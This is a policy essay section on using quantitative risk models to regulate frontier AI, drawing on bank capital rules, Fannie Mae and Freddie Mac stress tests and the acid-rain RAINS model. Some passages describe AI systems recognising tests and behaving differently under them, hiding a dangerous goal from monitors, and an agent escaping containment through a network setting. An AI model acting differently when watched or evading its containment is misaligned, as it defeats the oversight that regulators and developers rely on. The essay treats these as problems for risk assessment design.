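Developers have even more room to game the choice of scenarios. SaferAI favoured scenarios in which it expected AI to help attackers, and a developer could do the opposite. In two of SaferAI's nine scenarios, expected harm appeared to fall, so a submission with only those two would have shown AI reducing harm. A developer could also divide one risk into many scenarios. If the $100 million threshold applies to each scenario separately, ten scenarios with an uplift of $94 million each would all pass, although together they add $940 million of harm. The regulator can prevent both by drawing up the list of scenarios itself and applying the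 threshold to their total.

The AI system can distort the figures even when the developer is honest. AI systems sometimes write in their reasoning that a task looks like a test, and they may behave differently when they recognise one. Suppose testers ask a system for help with an attack. It recognises 80% of their requests as tests and refuses all of those, but it helps with half of the requests it takes to be real. The testers will find that it helps 10% of the time, while criminals, whose requests are real, will get help 50% of the time. Running the same test thousands more times would make the 10% estimate more precise but would not correct for this difference.

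Banking has no close equivalent to this problem, since a loan does not behave differently during an inspection. Jackson and colleagues give a related reason why classical risk assessment suits AI badly: AI systems can fail in ways that mask their own errors. Reviewers can look for remarks about testing in the system's written reasoning, but their absence proves little, because training may have taught the system to omit them. A better check is to build tests from real users' requests and compare the results with logs of real use. Before release, those logs can come only from earlier systems or from a small group of early users. Until the comparison is possible, the risk model should give the refusal rate a wide range, however many tests the developer has run.

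### What limits gaming

After the financial crisis, banking regulators limited how much a bank could gain from using its own models. Under the final Basel III rules, the output floor stops a bank's models from reducing its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what a standard formula gives. A similar floor in the ransomware example would help, but it wouldn't prevent all gaming. If the regulator's standard calculation gave an uplift of $94.2 million, the developer could report no less than $68.3 million, which would rule out the shaded estimate of $22.9 million. But a developer could still shade its estimate enough to pass whenever the standard estimate was below about $138 million.

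AI has no standard formula yet. A regulator could start by setting default values for facts about the world that don't depend on the developer's system, such as how many criminal groups there are. If the number of groups and their attempts were fixed at the honest values, shading the other three inputs by 10% would bring the uplift down to $47 million instead of $22.9 million. The German data support limiting discretion this way. The mismatch between capital requirements and actual losses was much worse among banks that estimated all the inputs than among banks that estimated only the chance of default and used standard values for the rest.

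Common test portfolios help to identify lenient models. Plosser and Santos cite a 2012 exercise by Britain's Financial Services Authority, which found that banks gave different risk estimates for the same hypothetical set of loans. An AI regulator could invent an AI system, send every developer the same test results for it, and ask each to run its own risk model. If one developer's estimate were half the median, the regulator could examine that model first. The exercise would not detect a developer that uses a fair model but biases the inputs for its real system. Plosser and Santos also warn that formal comparisons may lead banks to report what they expect other banks to report. Such copying would be easy with only a handful of frontier developers, and it would make the estimates agree without making them more accurate.

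A rival model is harder to anticipate, particularly if it uses figures that the company produced for another purpose. In Germany, the interest rates that banks charged predicted defaults better than the official risk estimates did, because a bank loses money if it underestimates risk when setting a rate. A developer's sales material could be used in the same way. If a company tells customers that its system lets junior programmers do expert work, but tells the regulator that it gives junior hackers little help, a reviewer should ask why the claims differ. There may be a good reason, such as safeguards that block hacking but not ordinary programming.

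Selective testing is most directly addressed by having the developer commit to its inputs before the results are known. The developer would register its benchmarks, the number of tries, the scenarios and the rule for turning scores into probabilities, then report every result. The trial-based drug studies offer some support for this, though they differ from model-based ones in other ways, and finding no significant bias in them doesn't prove there was none. A developer could still run the tests privately before registering its plan. To prevent that, the regulator could pick some of the tests at random afterwards, or commission new ones. The plan has to cover judgements as well as formulas, since the German banks' models were fixed after approval and their estimates were still too low.

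Penalties deter gaming only if the expected penalty exceeds what the gaming saves. If a developer gains $50 million by avoiding a delay and has a 10% chance of getting caught, the fine has to exceed $500 million. Basel's penalty for inaccurate trading models could be smaller than the savings from understating risk. A bank's capital requirement was its reported value at risk times a multiplier, which rose from 3 to at most 4 as the model's failures accumulated. A bank that reported half its true value at risk and received the maximum multiplier would hold capital of 0.5 × 4 = 2 times its true value at risk, compared with 3 times for an honest bank. Any understatement of more than a quarter would reduce required capital even at the maximum multiplier, although the bank would also face closer scrutiny.

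The steps in the penalty mattered too. A bank's fifth failure within a year brought a higher multiplier and extra compliance costs. Begley and colleagues found that banks just over this threshold had almost five times as many failures in the next quarter as banks just under it. They argue that these banks had less to lose from further failures because they had already incurred much of the penalty. This explanation assumes that the quality of banks' models doesn't change abruptly at the threshold. If the penalty rose with each failure, banks would still have something to lose from the next one.

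An AI risk estimate is much harder to prove wrong than a trading model, which makes about 250 testable predictions a year. If a developer puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 and the true chance is 1 in 1,000, there is still a 99% chance that ten years will pass without one. Regulators can check some inputs after release, such as how often people get past the safeguards, but they can't wait for catastrophes to test the overall estimate. It makes more sense to punish conduct they can prove, such as hiding an unfavourable test result or leaving out a scenario the company's own staff had raised. This would also spare honest developers whose estimates turn out to be wrong.

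### Is prose harder to game?

A developer that submits only prose can also game its risk assessment, and with less effort. Suppose its policy allows release once safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk, and a test then shows that 5% of attackers get through. The developer can decide that 5% is sufficient, but it could have said the same about 8%, and nobody could show that the standard had moved. With a numerical threshold, the developer would have to change an input or a formula to justify release, and a reviewer could compare the two versions.

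Even so, the bank studies show that access to a model isn't enough. Supervisors examined the German models before approving them, and the estimates were still too low.

Gamed numbers are still easier to detect when there is something to compare them with. The researchers found the banks' bias by comparing their estimates with defaults, trading losses and other banks' figures for the same loans. They could not have done this if the banks had only described their loans as "low risk". For AI, reviewers can make such comparisons for test scores and for how often attackers get past safeguards, but not yet for the number of people who would take up crime because of a new AI system, or for the chance of a catastrophe. A developer can bias those inputs with almost as little risk of being caught as if it had used only words, though a reviewer can at least see which value it chose and how the result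 changes if that value is wrong.

The comparisons that exposed the banks also needed data from many banks in the same format. An AI regulator that lets each developer define its own scenarios and inputs will not have comparable data, even if every developer hands over a complete working file.

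## Publishing and updating the model

A regulator that wants comparable figures could write one standard risk model, publish it and make every company use it. The United States did this with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies central to its housing market. Their regulator never re-estimated the model, and both companies kept passing the test based on it until the government had to rescue them.

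### The stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders or guarantee them against default. By 2008 they owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American home loans. A 1992 law created a regulator for them, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and required it to set their capital requirements with a stress test, which calculates how much a company would lose in a severe downturn. Each company needed enough capital to survive ten bad years, plus another 30% of that amount. The law also required the test to be public and specific enough for anyone with the data to run it.

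OFHEO took almost a decade to finish the rule and published every equation and parameter. The test took effect in 2002, and both companies reported more capital than it required in all 24 quarters through June 2008. Fannie Mae's corrected accounts later showed that it had only just met the requirement in 2003 and had fallen short of a separate legal minimum in 2002 and 2003. In September 2008 the government took control of both companies, which eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

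*The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen) attributes much of the failure to old data. OFHEO estimated its model of borrower behavior from mortgages made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it. For late 2007 and 2008, the model predicted that about 0.5% of the companies' 30-year fixed-rate mortgages would default within two years, but between 2% and 2.5% did.

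To find out what updating would have achieved, Frame and colleagues rebuilt the part of the model that covered these mortgages, which made up about three-quarters of the companies' business. They kept OFHEO's equations but re-estimated the parameters every quarter from the previous seven years of loans. This alone halved the forecast errors after 2006. In data from before 2000, borrowers who had put down less than 10% of the price were about four times as likely to default as those who had put down at least 40%. By the end of 2008, they were 16 times as likely. A third version added information that OFHEO had left out, such as local unemployment and county house prices.

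They then ran all three versions through OFHEO's imagined downturn. The law already required the companies to hold capital equal to 0.45% of the mortgages they guaranteed, so the test could give a warning only when it asked for more than that:

| Version of the model | First asks for more than 0.45% | Capital needed at the time of the rescue |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | third quarter of 2008, when the rescue took place | 0.51% |
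| Same equations, updated every quarter | fourth quarter of 2007 | 1.7% |
| Updated, with extra variables | near the end of 2007 | 3.7% |

Updating would therefore have given about nine months' warning, by which time house prices were already falling. The imagined downturn was also too mild. In it, prices rose slightly for ten quarters and then fell 11% from their peak, while the real fall was 18%. With the real price path, the best version gives a warning about two years before the rescue, but nobody could have known that path in 2006. The test also ignored loans the companies would make in future, which new parameters would not have fixed. More than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007.

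The reason OFHEO never updated the model is harder to establish. Any change to the rule had to go through public notice and comment, and OFHEO had interpreted the law as requiring it to publish every parameter. Frame and colleagues say they "believe" that these requirements, together with the companies' political power, made meaningful changes extremely difficult. The companies spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007, and OFHEO depended on Congress for its budget every year. *Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure*, an earlier draft by Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2013), argued more firmly that disclosure had done harm by letting the companies take risks the model measured badly and "manage to the stress test". But it also states in a footnote that it is unclear exactly why OFHEO never updated the model.

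Their results are better evidence that the model was stale than that the companies gamed it. If the companies had deliberately sought out borrowers whose poor credit scores the model ignored, adding credit scores should have improved the forecasts a good deal, but it made no significant difference. OFHEO also issued technical amendments to the rule in December 2006, so the procedure did not prevent every change. The regulator was weak in several ways, so a single case can't show how much the disclosure requirement mattered on its own.

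### Should the Federal Reserve publish its models?

The US Federal Reserve has stress-tested the largest banks since 2009 and for most of that time published only part of its models. The results help set each bank's stress capital buffer, an extra layer of capital of at least 2.5% of its risk-weighted assets. In 2019 the Fed explained that it would not disclose everything because banks could then improve their results "without actually changing the risks they face" (quoted by the campaign group Better Markets, 2026).

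In December 2024 the Fed announced that it would change its approach, and banking groups sued it the same month. Michelle Bowman, now its vice chair for supervision, complained that it had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable", according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*. The case is on hold while the reforms proceed. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) proposed to publish full documentation of the models every year and to invite comments on each year's scenarios and on any material change to a model. The Fed released the documentation for the 2026 models with the proposal.

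The banks' legal argument resembles Eisai's complaint against NICE. In a joint letter with five other associations, the Bank Policy Institute (2026) argued that the models impose binding requirements and so have the force of law, and that the people they bind must therefore be able to see them and comment. Michael Barr, a Fed governor who opposed the change, had said in a 2025 speech that banks were already "far from uninformed" (GARP, 2026). The banks did have a good deal of information, but so did Eisai, and it still couldn't test the model used in the decision against it.

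The banks also expected comments to make the models more accurate. In their letter, they pointed out small errors that would be easy to fix: the models could count the same loss twice in some places, and 50% appeared in the documentation sometimes as "0.50" and sometimes as "50".

In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) predicted a "one-way ratchet" in which banks use their comments to object to whatever raises their requirements and keep quiet about whatever lowers them. This can make a model worse even when every objection is correct. Suppose a model has ten errors that cancel out, five that each raise the estimate by 5% and five that each lower it by the same proportion. If the banks report only the first five and the regulator fixes them, the estimate ends up 22% too low. A regulator that invites comments therefore needs to pay somebody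 to look for errors that lower the estimate.

The Fed wrote in its proposal that fuller disclosure would help banks judge how changes in their business would affect their results. It presented this as useful for planning, while Better Markets called it "the very definition of gaming". Suppose the published model predicts that two kinds of loan would each lose 5% in a downturn, but one of them would really lose 8%. A bank that moves $100 billion from the safer kind to the riskier kind adds $3 billion to its losses in a real downturn and nothing to its losses in the test. An AI developer could do something similar if a published model used a 20% miss rate for every approved monitoring team. The developer could cut its team until it missed 60% of attackers, and three times as many would get through with no change in the estimate.

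Barr also worried about a "model monoculture", in which banks copy the Fed's model and stop investing in their own. If five banks have independent models, each with a 20% chance of missing a particular danger, the chance that all five miss it is about 1 in 3,000, compared with 20% if they all use the same model. Real models are never fully independent, so the loss of protection would be smaller, but it would be in addition to the bias in banks' own models.

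### The final rule and what nobody knows yet

On September 30, 2026, the Fed adopted the stress-test reforms by six votes to one, with Barr dissenting. 鲍 reports in Wallstreetcn's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* that the final rules largely match the proposals. The Fed will take comments every year on scenarios and material model changes, and from 2028 it will average each bank's two most recent results. It expects capital requirements to become about 50% less volatile, with little change in their overall level.

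Averaging alone could produce that reduction, since it halves the typical year-to-year change if each result is independent of the last. It also makes the results slower to reflect an increase in risk. With a $100 million threshold, an AI system whose estimated uplift rose from $60 million to $130 million would average $95 million and pass for another year.

The comment process has already slowed one update. In February 2026 the Fed decided to keep the banks' existing buffers until 2027 so that it could first consider comments on the models. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, objected that this froze the buffers "at outdated levels". Bowman replied that waiting would let the Fed correct any deficiencies in the models, according to RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026).

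An outdated requirement can be stricter than an updated one would be. Campbell (2026) reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that the June 2026 test produced the smallest fall in the banks' combined capital since 2020. Buffers based on that test might well have been lower than the frozen ones, although Barr had also complained that changes to the models made the test milder.

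Nobody yet knows whether publication makes the tests better or worse. Barr calculated that three of the revised models would have raised the banks' projected capital in the 2024 or 2025 test by about $115 billion. The Fed expected changes to its revenue model to offset most of this, but Barr doubted the offset would last, because that model relies partly on the banks' own estimates. He also noted that the proposal acknowledged that gaming would increase but did not try to estimate by how much.

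Researchers could look for gaming by checking whether, since the documentation came out in October 2025, banks have moved into the loans that the published models treat most favourably. They would still need to separate gaming from ordinary changes in the market. The most important test of the new system will be a severe recession, when it will be too late to withdraw the documents. Barr made this point about the proposal, and it is a good reason for an AI regulator to start with confidential models. The regulator can publish them later if secrecy proves to be a bigger problem than gaming.

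### How an assumption goes stale

OFHEO's parameters went out of date as the mortgage market changed. An assumption can also go out of date because a company changes its own product, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX. The aircraft had software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. Dominic Gates reported in the Seattle Times investigation *Flawed analysis, failed oversight* (2019) that the safety assessment Boeing sent to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gave the limit of that movement as 0.6 degrees. After flight tests, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees but did not update the assessment. MCAS could also act again each time the pilots corrected it. In October 2018 and March 2019, it responded to false readings from a single sensor, and the two crashes that followed killed 346 people.

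A reviewer who had only the file could not have found the mistake, as with the wrongly laid cables at Browns Ferry. The assessment had another weakness, which was that it relied on pilots to recognise a malfunction and counter it quickly. But FAA engineers could not tell from the old figure how dangerous a malfunction would be if the pilots did not.

The FAA had rules on when to reopen an analysis. Nicas, Kitroeff and colleagues (2019), in the New York Times article *Boeing Built Deadly Assumptions Into 737 Max*, found that the rules did not require a second look at MCAS, because the changes to it did not affect how the plane flew in extreme situations. The new danger arose in ordinary flight. An AI developer could make an equally important change by giving its system a new tool or more time to work on each task. Either change could make one of the risk model's inputs false, even if nobody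 edited the model.

AI systems also improve much faster than aircraft or mortgage markets change. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, checks whether AI systems can break into simulated company networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026 an AI system beat the institute's small, weakly defended range for the first time. On December 1 the institute reported that two OpenAI systems had compromised its hardest range in every run they completed (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*). OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never compromised that range, and the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

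The test was in some ways easier than a real attack because the systems' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the attackers extra access at the start. It therefore provides little evidence about the chance of getting into a network, which is 0.25 in the invented ransomware example. It is more informative about the two later steps, gaining administrator rights (0.55) and encrypting the files (0.44). If attackers always completed both, which is the upper limit, the 1,440 attempts would produce 360 successful attacks instead of about 87, and the uplift would rise from $94.2 million to $640 million. Active defenders would bring the real figure well below that, but any figure above $100 million changes the decision.

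The number of attempts may need revision too. At $168 per attempt, a criminal group's 12 attempts a year would cost about $2,000, so the price of using the AI system would hardly deter a professional gang.

### Updating by calendar and by event

The Fed proposed to update on a fixed schedule. According to Mondaq's *US Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency*, it would publish scenarios for comment by October 15 and final documentation of the models by May 15 in the year of the test. With fixed dates, updates don't depend on anyone noticing or admitting that something has changed. Companies can also plan around the dates, and outsiders know when to comment.

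But allowing time for public comment slows updates. The Fed proposed to base each test on banks' accounts from September 30 instead of December 31, and conceded that this would add a quarter of "staleness". The Bank Policy Institute calculated that a buffer taking effect on January 1 could be based on data 15 months old. By the end of the buffer's year in force, the data would be 27 months old. On that schedule, a capability estimate in use in December 2026 would describe the AI systems of September 2024. Even a yearly update completed in May 2026 would have left the April cyber-range result in use until May 2027.

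Updates triggered by events can be much faster. The assumption register already lists what would overturn each input, so a developer and a regulator could turn those entries into rules. For the ransomware model, they might agree on these:

| Event | What to update | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A new version of the AI system, or a new tool for it | All three chances of success | Before release |
| A test result outside the range in the register | The input concerned and those linked to it | Two weeks |
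| An attack by a route that the model leaves out | The list of scenarios | One month |
| Police or insurers' counts that differ from the baseline by more than 20% | Criminal groups and attempts | Three months |

The 737 MAX case suggests that the first of these triggers should be broad. If it covered only changes the developer considers dangerous, the decision would depend on the analysis that may be out of date. It is safer to list the kinds of change that always count and let the developer explain, in a line or two, why a particular one makes no difference. The triggers should also cover both events that raise the developer's estimate and events that lower it, so that the developer can't report only the latter.

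Somebody still has to notice the event, and the developer is usually best placed to do so. Expiry dates would help. A capability input might revert to a cautious value after three months unless someone has confirmed it. In the ransomware example, the chance of getting into the network would rise from 0.25 to 0.34, the experts' highest estimate. The uplift would rise to about $157 million, and the system would fail until the developer supplied newer evidence. The companies OFHEO regulated had no such reason to ask for an update, because the old parameters suited them.

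### Who may change a model with legal force

A developer that finds an error in its own risk model can correct the file the same day. But once a regulator uses a model to decide whether a company may release a product or pay a dividend, changing the model can amount to changing the law. Congress wrote some of the assumptions in OFHEO's model into the statute, including how far interest rates would move in the imagined downturn, so OFHEO could not change them. In its 2025 proposal, the Fed asked whether it should write its models into its regulations. That would give banks the most certainty, but each new parameter might then require an amendment.

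The Fed chose to take comments only on "material" changes, while the banks wanted to comment on all changes. Letting small changes through quickly is sensible, but the threshold for "material" has to apply to their combined effect. With a 5% threshold for each change, ten successive 4% cuts could lower the estimate by about a third without anyone outside hearing about them.

A regulator could also give legal force to a procedure instead of fixed numbers. Frame and colleagues' reconstruction shows how this might have worked for OFHEO. The rule could have set out the equations, the data source and a quarterly schedule for updating the parameters, which would then have changed without a new rule. Anyone with the data could still have run the test. For AI, a rule could include a published formula for calculating a capability input from the latest official test results.

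This works only while the test still distinguishes between systems. Once AI systems succeed in every run on the hardest range, the next system can't score any higher, even if it is much more capable. Someone then has to choose a harder test and ask experts what its scores mean for real attacks, and both steps involve judgements that companies will want to challenge.

In urgent cases, the regulator needs the power to act first and take comments afterwards. American agencies can do this for some rules if they show good cause. An AI regulator could raise an input as soon as a result like December's came out and publish its reasons as far as security allowed. The change would lapse after six months unless the regulator confirmed it after considering comments. A change that lowered the risk estimate enough for a failing system to pass would have to wait for review. A developer whose system failed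 because of a mistaken increase could lose months of sales. A short deadline for hearing its objections would limit that loss, but the regulator would have to rule on them while the experts still disagreed about the new number.

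## Deciding when the parties still disagree

A developer and a regulator who disagree about a risk estimate may differ over an input, over the model's structure, over which routes to harm exist, or over how much risk is acceptable. All of these occur in AI. Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. An editable model helps with each kind of dispute, but it can't settle them all. In the invented ransomware example, they might look like this:

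| Disagreement | Example | What the parties can do with the model | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An input | Attackers get into the network in 25% or 30% of attempts | Check whether the difference changes the decision | A trial |
| Structure | All companies are alike, or half have weak defences | Run both versions | Records of past attacks, in part |
| Scenarios | Criminals might also attack through a supplier's software | Add the route and recalculate | Evidence about that route, but nothing can prove the list complete |
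| Acceptable risk | The limit should be $50 million or $100 million | See which AI systems each limit would stop | A political decision |

The model helps most with disagreements about inputs, because the parties can find out whether a difference matters before they pay anyone to resolve it. If the limit were $80 million, the system would fail at both 25% and 30%, and a trial to choose between them would waste money. Disagreements about structure are harder to resolve, because police records can rule out some versions of the model but don't show how criminals will organise themselves once they have a better tool. The dispute over whether experts should estimate the total directly is also about structure.

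People sometimes argue about an input when they really disagree about acceptable risk. A regulator can test for this by asking each side what it would decide if the other side's figure were correct. If the developer would release the system even with an uplift of $129 million, and its critic would refuse even at $94 million, no trial will resolve their disagreement.

### Bargaining over the seabed

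In the 1970s, the countries negotiating the Law of the Sea treaty had to agree on what companies would pay to mine the deep ocean floor, which lies outside any country's waters. Some people claimed the minerals there were worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Industrial countries wanted terms their companies could afford, and developing countries wanted a large share of the profits. Commercial mining had not begun, so neither side had accounts from a real mine to cite.

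A team at MIT published a computer model of a mine's costs in 1978, and negotiators used it to explore the effects of different financial terms. In *The computer as mediator*, Sebenius (1982) studied four negotiations that used models and argued that a model can do some of a mediator's work if it appears independent and credible. Opponents can test proposals on the same model. Delegates can also say that the analysis "convinced" them to change position, which is easier than conceding to the other side.

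A model can also help the parties use a disagreement to reach a deal. According to Braeuninger and Koenig (2000), Sebenius's work on the mining terms considered differences in the parties' probability estimates and aversion to risk. Suppose developing countries think a mine has a 60% chance of making a $1 billion profit, the mining company thinks the chance is 20%, and they are arguing over a fixed payment of $100 million. If the company offers 30% of any profit instead, the developing countries expect to receive $180 million and the company expects to pay $60 million. Both prefer the profit share to the fixed payment, even though they still disagree about the mine's chances.

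*Negotiating the Law of the Sea* (Sebenius, 1984) recounts how the talks produced a detailed agreement on the finances of mining and of a new international mining body. The United States then rejected the results. Its objections to the mining provisions, and those of other industrial countries, delayed wider acceptance of the treaty. Broadus and Hoagland found it ironic that the economic prospects for mining were crumbling at the same time. In 1994, countries adopted a separate agreement on how to implement the mining rules.

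Sebenius warned in the earlier article that a model may be irrelevant where the negotiators' basic values or ideologies clash. A cost model can help delegates judge whether a mine could stay viable under a given fee, but not whether the metal should belong to everyone or to the first company that reaches it.

### Bargaining over acid rain

The RAINS model was used for longer and with more success. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute in Austria, began work on it in 1983 to help European governments agree on cuts in air pollution. The model linked how much pollution each country produced and what it would cost to cut, where the wind carried it, and how much damage it did where it landed. After a few hours of training, an official could use the model to estimate what a proposed rule would cost or achieve, usually within minutes.

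Negotiators had been planning for every country to cut its sulphur emissions by 60%. The plan ignored large differences between places, although it looked fair. Limestone soils neutralise acid, while granite soils do not. Suppose two countries each emit 100,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide. Cuts cost €100 a tonne in the first and €500 in the second, and only the first country's pollution lands on granite. Cutting both countries' emissions by 60% costs €36 million. Cutting the first country's emissions by 80% and leaving the second's unchanged costs €8 million and protects the granite soil better.

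The negotiators came to accept a measure called the critical load, the amount of acid an ecosystem can take each year without long-term damage. In 1992 they asked IIASA to compare several plans. Under one, pollution would exceed the critical load in 7% of ecosystems, down from 30% in 1990. With small changes, that plan became the basis of a treaty that 33 governments agreed to in 1994. *How Science and Policy Combined to Combat Air Pollution Problems* (Hordijk and Amann, 2007) puts the saving over the uniform cut at several billion euros a year.

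Hordijk and Amann both led work on RAINS, so they had reason to think well of it. Sulphur dioxide emissions in Europe fell by more than 60% over 20 years, but in their own chart they attribute part of the reduction to changes in the energy supply. The negotiators adopted one of the model's scenarios almost unchanged, which is stronger evidence of its influence than the fall in emissions.

Governments on both sides of the Iron Curtain trusted RAINS partly because scientific organisations in East and West funded IIASA and because its researchers came from many countries. The team reviewed the input data with each government and published it online. According to MIT OpenCourseWare slides that draw on a 1999 study, the governments also supplied data, the modellers worked closely with policymakers, and negotiators compared three models. The team built RAINS from existing models wherever it could,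 and scientists from many countries reviewed it, according to *Acid rain in Europe*.

Good modelling may not be enough. *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* notes that attitudes to models of acid rain differed between Europe and North America, and that countries agreed the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer without using a model.

AI governance could reproduce some of these conditions. Several governments could fund an institute that no developer controls, and its staff could go through each developer's data with the people who produced it. The seabed case also suggests that rivals can accept a model of something that has never happened. But the parties in that case accepted the model as an aid to bargaining, which doesn't show that its forecasts were accurate.

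AI governance lacks other conditions that helped RAINS. Scientists can measure the acid in rain and the chemistry of soil, so a government that doubted RAINS could check much of it. Work on RAINS began 11 years before the 1994 treaty, while the results of AI capability tests can go out of date within months. The governments also had a shared gain to divide, because targeted cuts were cheaper overall. In a dispute over releasing an AI system, the developer may collect most of the gain while other people bear the risk.

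### What nobody can check

Experience can't confirm a low estimate of catastrophic risk within any useful time. Being 95% confident from experience alone that the yearly chance is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe. Four hundred nuclear reactors together accumulate 30,000 reactor-years in 75 years. But for a catastrophe that AI could cause only once, each calendar year adds only one year of experience. Even a model with several accurate inputs may be badly wrong overall.

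Nobody can check that the list of scenarios is complete either, so the total may be only a lower bound. A regulator could estimate how many scenarios are missing by using a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose two teams work separately, one lists 40 scenarios, the other lists 30, and 24 appear on both lists. If each team was as likely to find one scenario as another, there are about 40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50 in all. The teams have found 46, so about four are missing. The true number is probably higher, because a scenario that is hard for one team to imagine is hard for the other too.

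Experts also disagree far more about catastrophic risk than about ransomware. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute organised one between people worried about AI and sceptics, many of whom were superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records). The two groups' estimates of the risk differed by orders of magnitude.

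Shared evidence may not close such a gap quickly. Suppose one group puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and the other at 0.1%, and both agree that an alarming test result is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. When the result arrives, the worried group should move to about 53% and the sceptics to about 1%. Both groups have reasoned correctly, but they still disagree about what to do. After three such results, if each is independent evidence, the figures are 99% and 50%, and almost anyone would act, but by then it may be too late.

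Averaging doesn't solve the problem either. The ordinary average of 10% and 0.1% is about 5%, and the geometric average is 1%. The choice between them is as arbitrary as the one Lewis and colleagues criticised in the Reactor Safety Study.

Loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction, is much harder to model than cyber misuse. A model of ransomware starts from crimes that already happen. Police count them, insurers price them, and security researchers have catalogued the steps. The modeller has to estimate only what AI adds. For loss of control there is no comparable baseline, and nobody knows the steps. A crude model might multiply three probabilities:

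- that the system has a dangerous goal, between 1% and 30%
- that it hides this from its monitors, between 1% and 50%
- that it does catastrophic damage before anyone stops it, between 1% and 20%

These ranges are invented, but none is absurdly wide. Multiplying them gives a range from one in a million to 3%, a factor of 30,000. By contrast, varying the most influential input in the ransomware model across its plausible values changed the uplift only from $65 million to $181 million.

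The three probabilities also depend on each other, since a system skilled enough to hide a goal is probably better at acting on it. Criminal groups make separate decisions, so some mistakes about them average out, whereas every copy of an AI system may share the same flaw. Tests also help less, because a system with something to hide may behave well when it recognises that it is being tested. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the uncertainty to how these systems are made. Developers fit billions or trillions of numerical settings to data instead of designing each part, so they have no blueprint that explains what the system will do.

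### Rules for deciding anyway

A regulator has to approve or refuse a system even if the experts never agree. The simplest rule is a numerical threshold. American nuclear regulators use a benchmark of one case of core damage in 10,000 years of reactor operation. A group of 100 reactors that just met this benchmark would have about one case a century. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives other examples. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In British nuclear power, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

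The wide band between the two British limits is useful when experts disagree. Within it, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. If an operator's estimate is 1 in 500,000 and a reviewer's is 1 in 50,000, the estimates differ tenfold, but both fall in the band and lead to the same duties. An AI regulator could set similar limits for ransomware by approving an uplift below $20 million, refusing one above $200 million, and requiring extra safeguards in between. The developer's estimate of $94 million and the reviewer's estimate of $129 million would then both lead to extra safeguards.

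Bands can't resolve a disagreement of several orders of magnitude. The rule also has to specify which estimate counts, because a system might pass if the rule uses the average estimate but fail if it requires 95% confidence that the harm is below the limit.

Koessler and colleagues think AI risk estimates are too unreliable for decisions to follow automatically from a risk threshold. They recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, which testers can check more reliably. In the ransomware model, the uplift reaches $100 million when attackers get into about 25.8% of networks. Experts could judge what score on a hacking test corresponds to that rate, and any system that reached that score would need stronger safeguards. The parties would make this judgement before a particular product is waiting for approval, though it would be no more accurate.

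Touzet and colleagues propose combining probabilities with fixed limits. They compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that each sector demands guarantees against certain unacceptable events and uses probabilities for the rest. A fixed limit for AI might be that no system in training has a live internet connection. Someone who puts the chance of an escape at 1 in 100 and someone who puts it at 1 in 100,000 can both check whether the connection is off. Jackson and colleagues point to treaties that go further, such as those on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which ban the weapons outright instead of managing the risk.

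Fixed limits work better on an AI system's surroundings than on its behaviour, because these systems are opaque and nobody can yet guarantee what they will do. Touzet and colleagues therefore want research into systems whose safety developers can prove. Limits on the surroundings still need testing, since OpenAI's agent got out in September through a network setting that was supposed to contain it.

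A regulator can also reach a decision by comparing several models, even if the parties don't agree on the size of the risk. Suppose the regulator in the ransomware case is considering two extra safeguards, better monitoring and identity checks. In all three models, better monitoring would stop 30% of attacks made with the AI system. The developer and the reviewer think identity checks would stop 15%, but the underwriters behind the rival model put the figure at only 5% because they expect criminals to use stolen accounts.

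| Extra safeguard | Uplift in the developer's model | Uplift in the reviewer's version | Uplift in the rival model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $94 million | $129 million | $120 million |
| Identity checks | $68 million | $98 million | $110 million |
| Better monitoring | $42 million | $66 million | $60 million |

Monitoring is the best option in every model and brings every estimate below $100 million. The regulator can require it and approve the release while the experts still disagree about the true figure. This agreement between the models is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because all three use the same 30% value. If that value came from a single test that overstated how well monitoring works, all three models could be wrong.

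Precaution is the usual proposal when estimates diverge too far for any of this, but some precautions need no special rule because they are worth their cost even on the lower estimate. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and the two groups put its chance at 10% and 0.1%. Better containment that costs $200 million and halves the chance is worth $500 million by the sceptics' figures, so they should support it too. A delay that also halves the chance but costs $5 billion is worth $50 billion to the worried group but only $500 million to the sceptics, so the sceptics' estimate doesn't justify it.

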